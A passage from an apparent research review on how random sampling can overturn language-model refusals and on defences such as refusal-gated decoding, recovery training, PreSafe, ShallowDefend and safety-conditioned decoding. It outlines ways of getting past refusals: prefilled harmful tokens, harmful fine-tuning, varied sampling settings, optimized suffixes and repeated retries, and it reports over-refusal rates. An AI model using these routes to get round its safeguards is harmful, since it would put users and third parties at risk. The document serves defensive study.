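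2. The software generates a response greedily, one token at a time, and compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings.
3. If the text can no longer match any opening on the list, the software discards the probe and samples a response from the original prompt, using the chosen temperature and truncation rule.
4. If the text still matches, the software completes the greedy response and returns it.

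Suppose someone asks Qwen2.5, running at temperature 2, for help with a burglary. The greedy response starts with "I", which could begin several of the listed openings, and continues with "'m sorry", which completes one. The software therefore returns the greedy refusal. Someone who sends the request 100 times should get the same refusal each time, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding.

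If the question is how to blow up a balloon and the greedy response starts with "To", the software drops the probe after one token and samples normally, because no refusal opening on the list starts with that word. If the response had started with "I think", the probe would have lasted two tokens. For prompts that the models answered, the probe lasted 1.4 to 3.1 tokens on average, depending on the model. Restarting takes little compute because the software doesn't have to process the prompt again.

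When the gate releases a prompt to sampling, the possible responses have exactly the same probabilities as under direct sampling. Let g(x) be 1 if the greedy opening for prompt x matches the list and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of response y is then

Q(y | x) = g(x) × [y = y*] + (1 − g(x)) × P(y | x)

Here y* is the greedy response, the square bracket is 1 if y is y* and 0 otherwise, and P is the direct-sampling distribution. When g(x) is 0, Q equals P, because the software computes the gate before any random draw and then discards the probe's tokens. If it kept them, every answer about balloons would start with "To", even if direct sampling would produce that word only 30 per cent of the time.

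The same property limits the protection. If the gate releases a harmful prompt, a harmful response is exactly as likely as it would be without the gate.

### Learning the refusal openings

The list combines a standard set of refusal phrases, a few the researchers wrote by hand, and others the software learns for each model. To learn them, Howard and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful, and generated one greedy and ten sampled responses to each. The WildGuard classifier labelled the refusals. The software then searched for openings of 4 to 12 tokens that recurred among the refusals the standard set had missed.

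It kept an opening only if at least 98 per cent of the responses that began with it were refusals. This added between 2 openings (for Qwen2.5) and 20 (for the smallest Gemma model). The strict cut-off keeps the gate from classifying answers as refusals, but it also excludes openings such as "I can help", which can lead to either a refusal or an answer.

### Skipping the probe

A variant called RGD-residual first uses the kind of classifier described earlier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the greedy response will be a refusal. If the predicted probability is very low, the software samples immediately. If it is very high, the software returns the greedy response, even when its opening isn't on the list. Otherwise, it runs the ordinary probe.

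For Qwen2.5, the two thresholds were 0.21 and 0.97. On a validation set of 500 prompts, the classifier skipped the probe for 271 and wrongly released one refusal among them. It also recovered 17 of the 44 refusals that the text probe had missed. For Llama 3.1, no upper threshold was accurate enough, so the classifier could only send prompts to sampling.

The variant added at most 0.5 per cent to the median response time. For six of the seven models, that figure excludes the time spent reading the activations, which the researchers had computed in advance. The measurement for Llama 3.1 included that time, and the increase was still only 0.2 per cent.

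### Results and comparison with other gates

At temperature 2, refusal-gated decoding preserved an average of 98.3 per cent of the refusals that models gave under greedy decoding, compared with 91.9 per cent without it. This reduced the loss of refusals by almost four-fifths. At least 98.1 per cent of the prompts that a model didn't refuse under greedy decoding stayed on normal sampling. Their median response time rose by 2.2 to 4.3 per cent.

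Howard and colleagues compared this with a full greedy check, which generates up to 128 tokens before deciding, and with three prompt classifiers. Two of these, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, are separate safety models. The third, a truncated polynomial classifier, uses the target model's activations. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) introduced it as an extension of simple linear classifiers that also uses interactions between features and can use more computation on ambiguous prompts.

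In this comparison, the classifiers send the prompts they flag to greedy decoding and the rest to normal sampling, without blocking any. The table gives the range across models. For preservation, the range also covers the three prompt collections.

| Method | Greedy refusals preserved, T = 2 | Non-refusals left on normal sampling, JailbreakBench | Same, WildJailbreak | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
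| Llama Guard 4 | 91–99% | 86–94% | 93–97% | 4.5–18.7% |
| Shieldstral | 93–100% | 47–60% | 81–92% | 1.1–3.1% |
| Polynomial classifier | 94–100% | 23–39% | 79–89% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Full greedy check | 95–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 93–99% |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 95–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 2.2–4.3% |
| RGD-residual | 95–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 0–0.5% |

The classifiers do worst on JailbreakBench, whose harmless requests cover the same subjects as its harmful ones. With Qwen2.5, the polynomial classifier sent 72 of the 96 prompts the model didn't refuse to greedy decoding, and at least 63 of those were harmless. Users with harmless prompts would still get an answer, but it would be the same every time, without the variety a high temperature is meant to provide.

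This is partly because a safety classifier estimates whether a prompt is harmful, while the gate has to predict whether this model would refuse it. *Beyond Linear Probes* acknowledges that its experiments focused mainly on classifying harmful prompts. The researchers also used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for Shieldstral and the polynomial classifier, and a higher one would have diverted fewer prompts. The success of RGD-residual suggests that reading activations works well for this task when the classifier is trained to predict refusals and its thresholds are chosen carefully.

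The full check averaged 98.26 per cent preservation, no better than the short probe, but both used the same list of openings. A judge model that read the whole greedy response might catch refusals with unusual wording, though Howard and colleagues didn't test this. Their responses also stopped at 128 tokens, so a full check nearly doubled the time. If the answers ran to 1,000 tokens, checking 128 tokens first would add roughly 13 per cent.

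### Refusals that the gate misses

The next table shows what remains unprotected at temperature 2. The second column gives the share of greedy refusals that the probe missed, and the third shows how often sampling then produced something other than a refusal. The last two columns give the any-of-ten rate, as defined earlier for these models.

| Model | Refusals missed | Lost when sampled | Any-of-ten, direct | Any-of-ten, gated |
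|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3% | 20.6% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 7.4% | 28.3% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.8% | 28.5% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 7.6% | 22.7% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.2% | 36.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.7% | 29.3% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 40.4% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The gate helps at ordinary settings too. At temperature 1, it reduced Qwen2.5's any-of-ten rate from 17.2 to 9.6 per cent.

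Direct sampling overturned about 8 per cent of all Llama 3.1's greedy refusals, but 40 per cent of those that the probe missed. A model probably gives refusal a higher probability when it declines in stock phrases than when it hedges, so a list of stock phrases protects the refusals that sampling is least likely to overturn. The list still covers most of the refusals that sampling overturns, because hedged refusals are a small minority for most models.

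Howard and colleagues examined the 715 greedy refusals that the probe missed across the seven models. About 37 per cent opened with a deflection, such as a statement that the model is there to provide factual information. Another 26 per cent opened by objecting to the request, for instance by calling it illegal, and 25 per cent were explicit refusals in words not on the list, such as "No, I cannot". In 23 cases, the probe produced a different opening from the earlier greedy run.

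Howard and colleagues say that the method offers no formal guarantee, because it depends on the list, on greedy decoding giving the same result each time, and on the judges who decide what counts as a refusal. A user who asks for a reply in French, or one that starts with a particular word, might get a greedy refusal that the list doesn't cover. Reasoning models are another open question, because a greedy probe might have to generate the whole chain of thought before reaching the start of the answer.

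An obvious remedy is to loosen the match, which the researchers tried on Llama 3.1. When the greedy token broke the match, the software checked whether the tokens that would continue it had a combined probability of at least 5 per cent. If so, it chose the most likely of those tokens and continued the probe. On WildJailbreak at temperature 2, preservation rose from 98.5 to 99.3 per cent. But on JailbreakBench, where preservation was already 100 per cent, the share of responses that matched the benchmark's own labels fell from 89 to 84 per cent. The looser match had started to create refusals that the model wouldn't have given under greedy decoding.

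A model could instead write its decision in a form that software can read exactly. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to assess the user's intent, write "comply" or "refuse", and only then reply. When they forced a model without this training to write "refuse", its reply was safe every time. A gate that read this label would not need a list of phrases. But under ordinary sampling the label is sampled at random, so the software would still have to choose it greedily or apply a threshold.

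### When the greedy decision is wrong

Refusal-gated decoding adds no protection when the greedy response complies, as it does after a successful jailbreak. Llama 3.1 refused 73.7 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts under greedy decoding and 75.7 per cent with the gate at temperature 2. With SafeDecoding, it refused 93.4 per cent in the same tests, but it also refused many more harmless requests.

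The gate also repeats every over-refusal that it detects. A user who asks again gets the same refusal, whereas under direct sampling another attempt may get an answer.

The gate blocks most of the changes that sampling makes towards answering but none of those towards refusing, so a model can refuse more often than it would under greedy decoding. With the gate at temperature 2, Gemma 4 E4B refused 86.2 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 85.0 per cent under greedy decoding. This is welcome for harmful prompts, but it also happens with harmless ones.

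Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, reject the premise that the model's decision deserves protection. Their software lets the model respond, then compares the response with a separate score that estimates whether the prompt should be refused. The score comes from fixed rules for clear cases and otherwise from a linear classifier that reads the model's activations. They train this classifier on what the model should do, whereas RGD-residual trains the same kind of classifier to predict what the model will do. If the model answers a prompt that scores high, the software substitutes a standard refusal. If the model refuses a prompt that scores low, the software asks it to try again with extra guidance. In all other cases, the response stands.

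On three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, correct refusals rose in all nine comparisons, by 12 to 44 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama 3.2 3B on the Do-Not-Answer collection, where refusals rose from 50 to 94 per cent. However, judges had found only 3 per cent of the original responses unsafe, so most of the new refusals replaced safe responses. The gain on HarmBench was more useful, since unsafe responses fell from 29 to 2 per cent. The same model's refusals of safe XSTest questions rose from 4 to 14 per cent.

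Chang and colleagues used deterministic decoding, so their results don't show how well the method works under random sampling. In principle, the method should catch some unlucky draws, because it inspects the response the model actually produced. No independent group appears to have tested refusal-gated decoding or compared it directly with this approach.

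## The view that the remedy lies outside decoding

Sampling can overturn a model's refusals, and steering and refusal-gated decoding both add software to compensate. Some researchers would rather train the model itself to refuse even after it has begun to comply, so that one unlucky token does less damage. Providers can also stop developers from choosing the sampling settings, and some already do.

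### Training a model to recover

In ordinary training examples, refusals begin at the first word. Qi and colleagues proposed adding examples in which a response starts with harmful content and then turns into a refusal. In one, the response to a request for bomb-making instructions begins with "Step 1: Gather phosphorus" and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request." People don't write like this, so ordinary training data is unlikely to contain such text.

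Each example combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training minimizes

−log P(r | x, h_1, …, h_k)

so the model learns to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half of the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on 256 of these combinations. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own earlier answers, so that its behaviour on ordinary requests would change as little as possible.

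The table shows how often attacks produced a harmful response before and after this training. The GCG attack adds an optimized string of characters to the request, and MaliciousInstruct is another collection of harmful requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
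| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The two rows on sampling settings use the method that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, which tries requests under many values of temperature, top-k and top-p. Llama 2 is now an old model, but these results are direct evidence that training can reduce the effect of sampling settings without any change to the decoding software. Training didn't remove the effect, since about one in nine HEx-PHI requests still produced a harmful response.

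The model seemed to lose little usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. That comparison doesn't show whether the model refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Protecting the opening during later fine-tuning

Later training can undo refusals very quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, six training steps raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most, so the researchers designed a second remedy that limits changes there. It multiplies the usual gradient for each token by a weight:

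w_t = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β_t)

Here p_old is the probability that the original safe model gives to the token in the training example, p_new is the token's current probability, and β_t sets how strict the limit is at position t. The weight starts at 1, as in ordinary training, and falls as p_new rises above p_old.

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has already made a token ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. The model can still learn new content, but learning a new way to open its responses is much harder.

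After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful responses 4.6 per cent of the time with this limit and 88.9 per cent without it. The limit also helped with harmless training data. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the harmful rate to 23.4 per cent without the limit but only to 3.2 per cent with it. The model's summaries scored nearly as well with the limit as without it.

The limited version of fine-tuning compared less favourably on maths. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K raised Llama 2's accuracy from 25.5 to 41.7 per cent, while the limited version raised it to 37.4. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the harmful rate only to 3.3 per cent, so the limited version lost accuracy with little room to reduce harm. Gemma 7B showed no such loss of accuracy.

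### Recovery in the middle of a response

A model that recovers from a bad opening may still fail later on, as Lyu and colleagues showed by inserting harmful text into the middle of a refusal. Their 2026 training method uses the same trick:

1. The software cuts a refusal at 32 random points and adds the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each one.
2. For each of the 32 results, it computes the average log-probability per token of the harmful answer's next words. It then subtracts the same average for the likeliest of four short refusals.
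3. It picks the result with the highest score, where the model is most inclined to continue the harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse from there.

The next table compares this with two other kinds of training on Llama 2 7B. It shows how often the model gave a harmful response when the researchers supplied 25 or 100 harmful tokens.

| Training | Mid-refusal, 25 | Mid-refusal, 100 | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 |
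|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from bad openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst point | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

The new method is far better against text in the middle of a refusal but no better against a bad opening. On Gemma 2 9B, it gave 13.8 per cent harmful responses after 25 tokens of a bad opening, compared with 7.1 per cent for training on bad openings. Random sampling probably causes most of its harm at the start, so training on bad openings may suit that problem just as well. The comparison isn't exact, because Lyu and colleagues always supplied 50 tokens when they trained on bad openings, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the number.

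Lyu and colleagues also mixed harmless instructions into the training to keep the model useful. But their main results cover only whether attacks succeed, so they don't show whether the model became less useful. The researchers present the method as a first attempt rather than a finished defence.

### Deciding before reasoning

Reasoning models need a different approach, because their responses begin with a discussion of the request. Chen and colleagues found that these models refuse far more often with their reasoning turned off. R1-7B failed to refuse 70.9 per cent of StrongReject prompts with reasoning on and 3.1 per cent with it off. But turning reasoning off also reduced accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, from 50 to 19 per cent, so leaving it off would be a poor solution.

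Their method, PreSafe, is meant to produce the safer decision while keeping the reasoning. They first record which prompts a safer model refuses, such as a reasoning model with its reasoning turned off, and train a small classifier to predict those decisions. They then give the reasoning model an extra layer that estimates the probability of refusal from the model's internal state before it writes any reasoning. Training pushes this estimate towards the classifier's. At the same time, the model learns from examples to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason normally about harmless ones. The classifier and the extra layer are needed only for training, so the finished model runs at its usual speed.

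PreSafe greatly reduced failures on StrongReject and also helped on the harder WildJailbreak prompts, where failure rates across six models fell from 51–64 per cent to 14–25 per cent. The extra layer seems to matter most for these harder prompts. For R1-7B, training on the examples alone cut failures from 66.0 to 11.2 per cent on StrongReject, but only from 64.4 to 53.6 per cent on WildJailbreak. Adding the layer cut them further, to 5.4 per cent on StrongReject and 18.8 per cent on WildJailbreak.

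Reasoning ability hardly changed. R1-7B's score on AIME fell from 50 to 46 per cent, or about one problem in 30, and its score on another maths test rose slightly.

After training, four of the six models refused more harmless requests, while the two Qwen3 models refused fewer. The trained models refused 7 to 14 per cent of 500 ordinary instructions, which is high for instructions that weren't chosen to sound dangerous.

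PreSafe also doesn't make refusals independent of the sampling settings, since failures still increased with temperature.

### Writing the decision down

ShallowDefend, which Ma and colleagues published in October 2026, trains the model to write "comply" or "refuse" before it replies. They designed it for attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and receives a reward for good ones. Each practice conversation is already labeled as harmful or harmless. In one version, the reward is 1 if the model's final decision matches the label and its reply isn't empty, and 0 otherwise, so no judge model is needed. Without the second condition, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and nothing else. Another version rewards replies that a judge model rates as safe, and allows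 a third decision, to redirect the user to something harmless.

The table shows the average share of safe responses on five sets of multi-message attacks, and the share of harmless questions refused on XSTest and XSB, a newer test of over-refusal.

| Model and reward | Safe responses | Refused on XSTest | Refused on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, label | 59.9% → 90.4% | 10.0% → 20.4% | 30.0% → 54.4% |
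| Llama 3.1 8B, judge | 59.9% → 92.9% | 10.0% → 21.6% | 30.0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, label | 46.1% → 93.4% | 7.2% → 26.4% | 15.6% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, judge | 46.1% → 87.6% | 7.2% → 16.8% | 15.6% → 42.6% |

Refusals on XSTest at least doubled in every case, which Ma and colleagues understate as somewhat higher over-refusal. Scores on six tests of general ability barely changed, but those tests bypass the chat format, so they would miss most effects of this training.

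In an appendix, the researchers tested whether sampling can change the decision by drawing 12 responses to each of 104 direct harmful requests across a range of temperature, top-p and top-k values. The trained models almost never switched to "comply". Before this training, Llama 3.1 with the same instructions occasionally did, and about two-thirds of the responses that followed were harmful.

This is encouraging, because a decision that holds up under sampling wouldn't need special decoding software to protect it. But the test was fairly easy. Even for the untrained models, at most 9 per cent of requests produced a harmful response in any sample. Disguised requests would leave more room for sampling to change the outcome.

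### Restricting the settings

A simpler change is for providers of hosted models to reject unusual sampling settings. Anthropic has done this in stages. It instructed developers migrating to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. It began rejecting any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record later steps.

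| Model or software | Date | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | temperature or top-p, but not both |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | non-default values return an error |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | non-default values return an error |
| Python library, version 1.0 | August 2026 | main request methods no longer include the three settings |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | the three settings can return an error |

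Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's reasoning models have similar restrictions, as mentioned earlier.

The release notes call the settings "long-deprecated" in the Python library but don't give safety as a reason for removing them. AI Beat (2026), a blog, reports that Anthropic considered the settings a poor way to control a model's output and written instructions more reliable. That reason concerns usability, so the change isn't evidence that Anthropic considered the settings dangerous.

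The restriction probably does little to make refusals more reliable. Anthropic never accepted temperatures above 1, its default, so developers could not have used the high temperatures at which Howard and colleagues found the largest losses. Developers have instead lost the option of a lower temperature or a tighter cut-off, which would keep the model closer to its most likely response. Haiku 5.5 can also reject requests that supply the start of its response. That restriction could help more, because it would block the attack that Qi and colleagues demonstrated with a few harmful tokens. The release notes give no safety reason for either restriction.

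Responses can also vary between attempts when the settings are fixed. Howard and colleagues found that repeated attempts got past some refusals by open-weight models even at temperature 1, so a user of a hosted model may still succeed by trying again.

### Costs and limits of these remedies

Training costs money, although these experiments needed only modest amounts of data. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests, and PreSafe used about 8,000 prompts. A less obvious difficulty is finding settings that work for each model. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 with four earlier safety methods, none improved on the original model until the researchers changed the method's setup, even though the same setups had worked on Llama 3.1. Their own method needed no such change. All these results come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it is uncertain how much data and tuning a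 much larger model would need for the same effect.

Fixed settings also prevent developers from lowering the temperature or tightening the truncation when they want more predictable output. For Sonnet 5, the main remaining control is the effort setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Effort affects how much work the model puts into a response, which isn't a substitute for controlling randomness. Developers can ask for a consistent style in written instructions, but this doesn't give them the same direct control over the probabilities.

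Testing also becomes harder. Tamba points out that developers can no longer set the temperature to 0 when they use Opus 4.7 or 4.8 to grade safety tests. Some borderline verdicts changed even at temperature 0, which makes this loss less serious. A bigger problem may be that outside researchers can't measure how different sampling settings affect these models' refusals.

They could also get a misleading answer without noticing. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error (OpenRouter, 2026). Someone who compared temperatures 0 and 1 through OpenRouter would be comparing two sets of responses generated at the same setting, and might conclude that temperature has no effect.

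Open-weight models are the hardest case because a provider can't restrict the settings of a model that runs on someone else's computer. Better refusal training comes with the weights, so it protects against an operator who raises the temperature without intending harm, but a determined user can fine-tune the model again. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. The limit they designed for the first few tokens works only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to apply it or has to use a company's service that imposes it.

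## Whether decoding can favour safe answers without loss of quality

The quality of a model's output can mean at least four things: whether the text is coherent and varied, whether answers to problems are correct, whether the model answers harmless requests, and how fast it responds. A decoding method may do well on one and badly on another. In separate tests, for example, SafeDecoding hardly changed Vicuna's score for general usefulness but reduced its accuracy on maths problems.

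### Why truncation alone can't favour safety

Ordinary truncation rules use the model's probabilities and ignore what the tokens mean. In the earlier invented example, top-p at 0.95 kept only the two likeliest openings, so the model always refused when these were "I" and "Sorry" and never refused when "Sure" and "Here" had the same probabilities instead.

The same argument covers every possible rule of this kind. If a rule makes refusal more likely on one prompt, it must make compliance more likely by the same amount on a prompt with the same probabilities but with the refusal and compliance labels swapped.

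Most decoding rules make the model's likely tokens more likely, so any tendency toward safe answers comes from the model's training. To favour safe answers specifically, the software needs another source of information. SafeDecoding uses a second model, and refusal-gated decoding uses a list of refusal openings.

### The closest safe distribution

Suppose the software could correctly label any complete response as safe or unsafe. The least disruptive way to rule out unsafe responses would be to sample from the distribution over safe responses that is closest to the model's own distribution, P. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Qi and colleagues used to compare chat models with their base versions. For a new distribution Q, the divergence D(Q, P) is the average of ln(Q(y) / P(y)) over complete responses y drawn from Q, measured in nats.

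Let e be the probability that the model's response to a given prompt is unsafe. Removing the unsafe responses and rescaling the rest gives the model's distribution conditioned on safety:

P_safe(y) = P(y) / (1 − e) for safe responses, and 0 for unsafe ones

Truncation can be applied to whole responses, removing those that are unsafe rather than those that are improbable. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) call the result the restricted output distribution.

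No other distribution that avoids unsafe responses is closer to the model. For every safe response, P(y) equals (1 − e) × P_safe(y). Substituting this into the divergence, for any Q that gives unsafe responses no probability, produces

D(Q, P) = D(Q, P_safe) − ln(1 − e)

The last term is the same for every such Q. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only when Q is P_safe. The smallest possible value is therefore −ln(1 − e). Einbinder and colleagues prove the same result for a single token.

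| Chance of an unsafe response, e | Minimum cost in nats | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1,000 |

The last column refers to sampling from this distribution by generating complete responses until one is safe and discarding the rest. When e is 0.01, the first response is safe 99% of the time, and the user then receives what the model would have written without this procedure.

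Exact conditioning would not cause over-refusal. If the model never gives an unsafe response to a harmless request, e is zero and nothing changes. Conditioning also can't lower accuracy as long as correct answers are safe, because it changes the probability of a correct answer from a to a / (1 − e), which is at least as high. Safe responses keep their relative probabilities, so they remain as varied as before.

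Conditioning on safety does not guarantee coherent responses. Suppose a model responds to a jailbreak with a harmful answer 90 per cent of the time, a refusal 5 per cent of the time and gibberish 5 per cent of the time. Gibberish is safe, so it would make up half of the responses after conditioning on safety. The software could require responses to be coherent as well as safe, which would raise the KL divergence between the conditioned and original distributions from 2.3 to 3.0 nats.

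The method is also slow. Users would see nothing until the software had generated and checked a complete response, and the request in the last row of the table would take 1,000 attempts on average. If the model could not generate a safe response, the software would never finish, so it would need to give a stock refusal after a set number of attempts.

### Conditioning one token at a time

Software can avoid discarding whole responses by adjusting each token as it generates it. Bayes' rule gives the exact adjustment:

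P_safe(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) = P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) × V_t / V_(t−1)

Here V_t is the chance that the response will end up safe if the model continues on its own after token t, and V_(t−1) is the same chance one token earlier. In other words, the software multiplies each token's probability by the chance of a safe response after that token, then rescales the results. The next table shows this calculation for the first token of an invented response.

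| Token | Model's probability | Chance of a safe ending | Product | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.130 | 34% |
| I | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.238 | 63% |
| Here | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 3% |

"Sure" remains fairly likely because a fifth of the responses that start with it end safely. Later adjustments would steer the text towards those endings.

The adjustment has to account for how likely each choice is to lead to a safe response. For example, a model might be equally likely to start with harmless sentence A or B, with the next sentence safe 10 per cent of the time after A and 90 per cent after B. Exact conditioning on safety would start with A only 10 per cent of the time. Software that resamples only unsafe sentences would still start with A half of the time. Its responses would be just as safe, but their distribution would have a KL divergence of 1.20 nats from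 the model's original one, instead of 0.69.

In outline, C-SafeGen's algorithm generates one claim at a time, usually about a sentence, and a guardrail model checks the text so far. If the guardrail flags the text, the algorithm goes back to the end of the previous claim and tries again. Kang and colleagues state a theorem that this reproduces the restricted distribution exactly if an unsafe beginning always makes the whole response unsafe and at least one safe response exists. The example with sentences A and B meets both conditions but gives a different result, so the theorem can't hold in general for an algorithm that goes back only one claim.

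### Controlled decoding and filtering

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) look for the next-token distribution that best balances high expected reward against low KL divergence from the model. They prove that this distribution multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the expected reward of the finished response and λ sets how much the reward counts. A separate network, called a prefix scorer, learns to predict V from unfinished text.

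If the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, V is the chance of a safe ending, but weighting tokens by exp(λV) differs from exact conditioning. In the example above, a λ of 2 gives "Sure" a 35 per cent chance, close to the exact result, while a λ of 10 gives it 0.1 per cent. No finite λ can rule a token out. With λ at 2, the probability of a token that always leads to an unsafe response falls by a factor of only 7.4 relative to one that never does.

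Mudgal and colleagues suggest that the reward could instead be the logarithm of a safety score. With λ at 1, this multiplies each token's probability by the geometric mean of the scores of its possible endings. If half of a token's endings score 0.99 and half score 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.50 but the geometric mean is 0.10. This method therefore penalises such a token much more than exact conditioning, which uses the ordinary average.

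The experiments used a small Google model and rewards for response length, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summary quality, so they don't measure refusals directly. One version sampled several short blocks of text and kept the best one. It matched the reward from choosing among complete responses with up to ten times fewer samples, which suggests a way to save time.

Einbinder and colleagues use a cut-off instead of an exponential. Their software draws a token from the model, keeps it if the estimated chance of a safe ending after that token is at least c, and otherwise draws again. This is a form of truncation in which the candidate set depends on safety. In the example, setting c to 0.5 leaves only "I" as a first token. That choice alone shifts the output 1.39 nats from the model's original distribution, while exact conditioning shifts it 0.97 nats over the whole response.

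In return, the cut-off makes it possible to limit needless interventions, which are changes to responses that would have been safe anyway. If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability p, and the software knows every V exactly, the filter interrupts at most this share of the safe responses:

c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

When c is 0.5, the limit is about 1 per cent if p is 0.99, but 100 per cent if p is 0.5, which provides no protection. The limit is therefore useful mainly for requests that the model already handles safely, including most harmless ones.

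### Estimating the chance of a safe ending

These methods all depend on V, which nobody can calculate exactly because a response can continue in too many ways. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by sampling 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens and having a judge model label them. Doing this during generation for 20 candidate tokens could take about 164,000 extra tokens for every token in the response. *ProbGuard* instead uses the samples to train a separate model, which predicts the risk from the next-token distributions at the start of a response. If the predicted risk is too high, the software stops the response.

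After ten tokens, the typical error in ProbGuard's predictions was between 0.07 and 0.26, depending on the model and the prompt set. The predictions were accurate enough to stop most jailbreaks. On Qwen3 8B, ProbGuard cut the success rate of six attacks from 54 to 0.8 per cent on AdvBench and from 38 to 0.7 per cent on HarmBench. But Huang and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, so ProbGuard may also stop many harmless responses.

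Sixteen samples are also too few to detect rare failures. If a response has a 1 per cent chance of ending unsafely, all 16 continuations will be safe 85 per cent of the time, and the training data will then record the risk as zero. An error of one percentage point barely affects the average accuracy of the predictions, but it matters a lot if someone can send the same request 100 times.

Judges also introduce errors. Huang and colleagues' judge missed 5.6 per cent of unsafe responses in a labelled test set and wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of safe ones. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the safe responses and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 39 per cent, although their higher rates may partly reflect a different definition of harmful.

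Small judging errors let through the most harmful responses where the model is least safe. Suppose the software used Huang and colleagues' judge to discard unsafe responses and try again, and the judge's errors were random. For a request with e at 0.01, about 0.06 per cent of the accepted responses would be harmful. With e at 0.9, the share would be about 35 per cent, because harmful responses would outnumber safe ones by nine to one before the check.

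Einbinder and colleagues prove that if estimates of V are off by at most η, the probability of any group of tokens under controlled decoding can change by at most tanh(λη/2). With λ at 10 and η at 0.1, that is 46 percentage points. With filtering, by contrast, errors change the result only if they move a token across the threshold, so filtering is more reliable when few tokens lie near it.

Einbinder and colleagues' limit on needless interventions assumes exact values, so they choose the threshold using a separate set of safe responses. This controls the rate of needless interventions on similar prompts. The next table shows the share of responses that a judge labelled harmless in one of their tests and the rate of needless interventions they allowed.

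| Prompts | No intervention | Controlled decoding | Filter | Needless interventions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The filter was safer than controlled decoding in all three cases, but the last column shows what share of safe responses it was allowed to change. A changed response can still be good, and Einbinder and colleagues found that the filter's responses stayed closer to the original model's than those of rival methods did. Even so, a setting that allows the filter to change up to 85 per cent of safe responses does little to preserve them. The same Llama model supplied the training labels and judged the results, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

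### Guarantees and their assumptions

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical guarantee of safety. They give each response a safety budget, which harmful text uses up, and count the response as safe if it stays within the budget. They prove that an optimal decoding policy keeps responses within budget "almost surely", meaning with a probability approaching 1.

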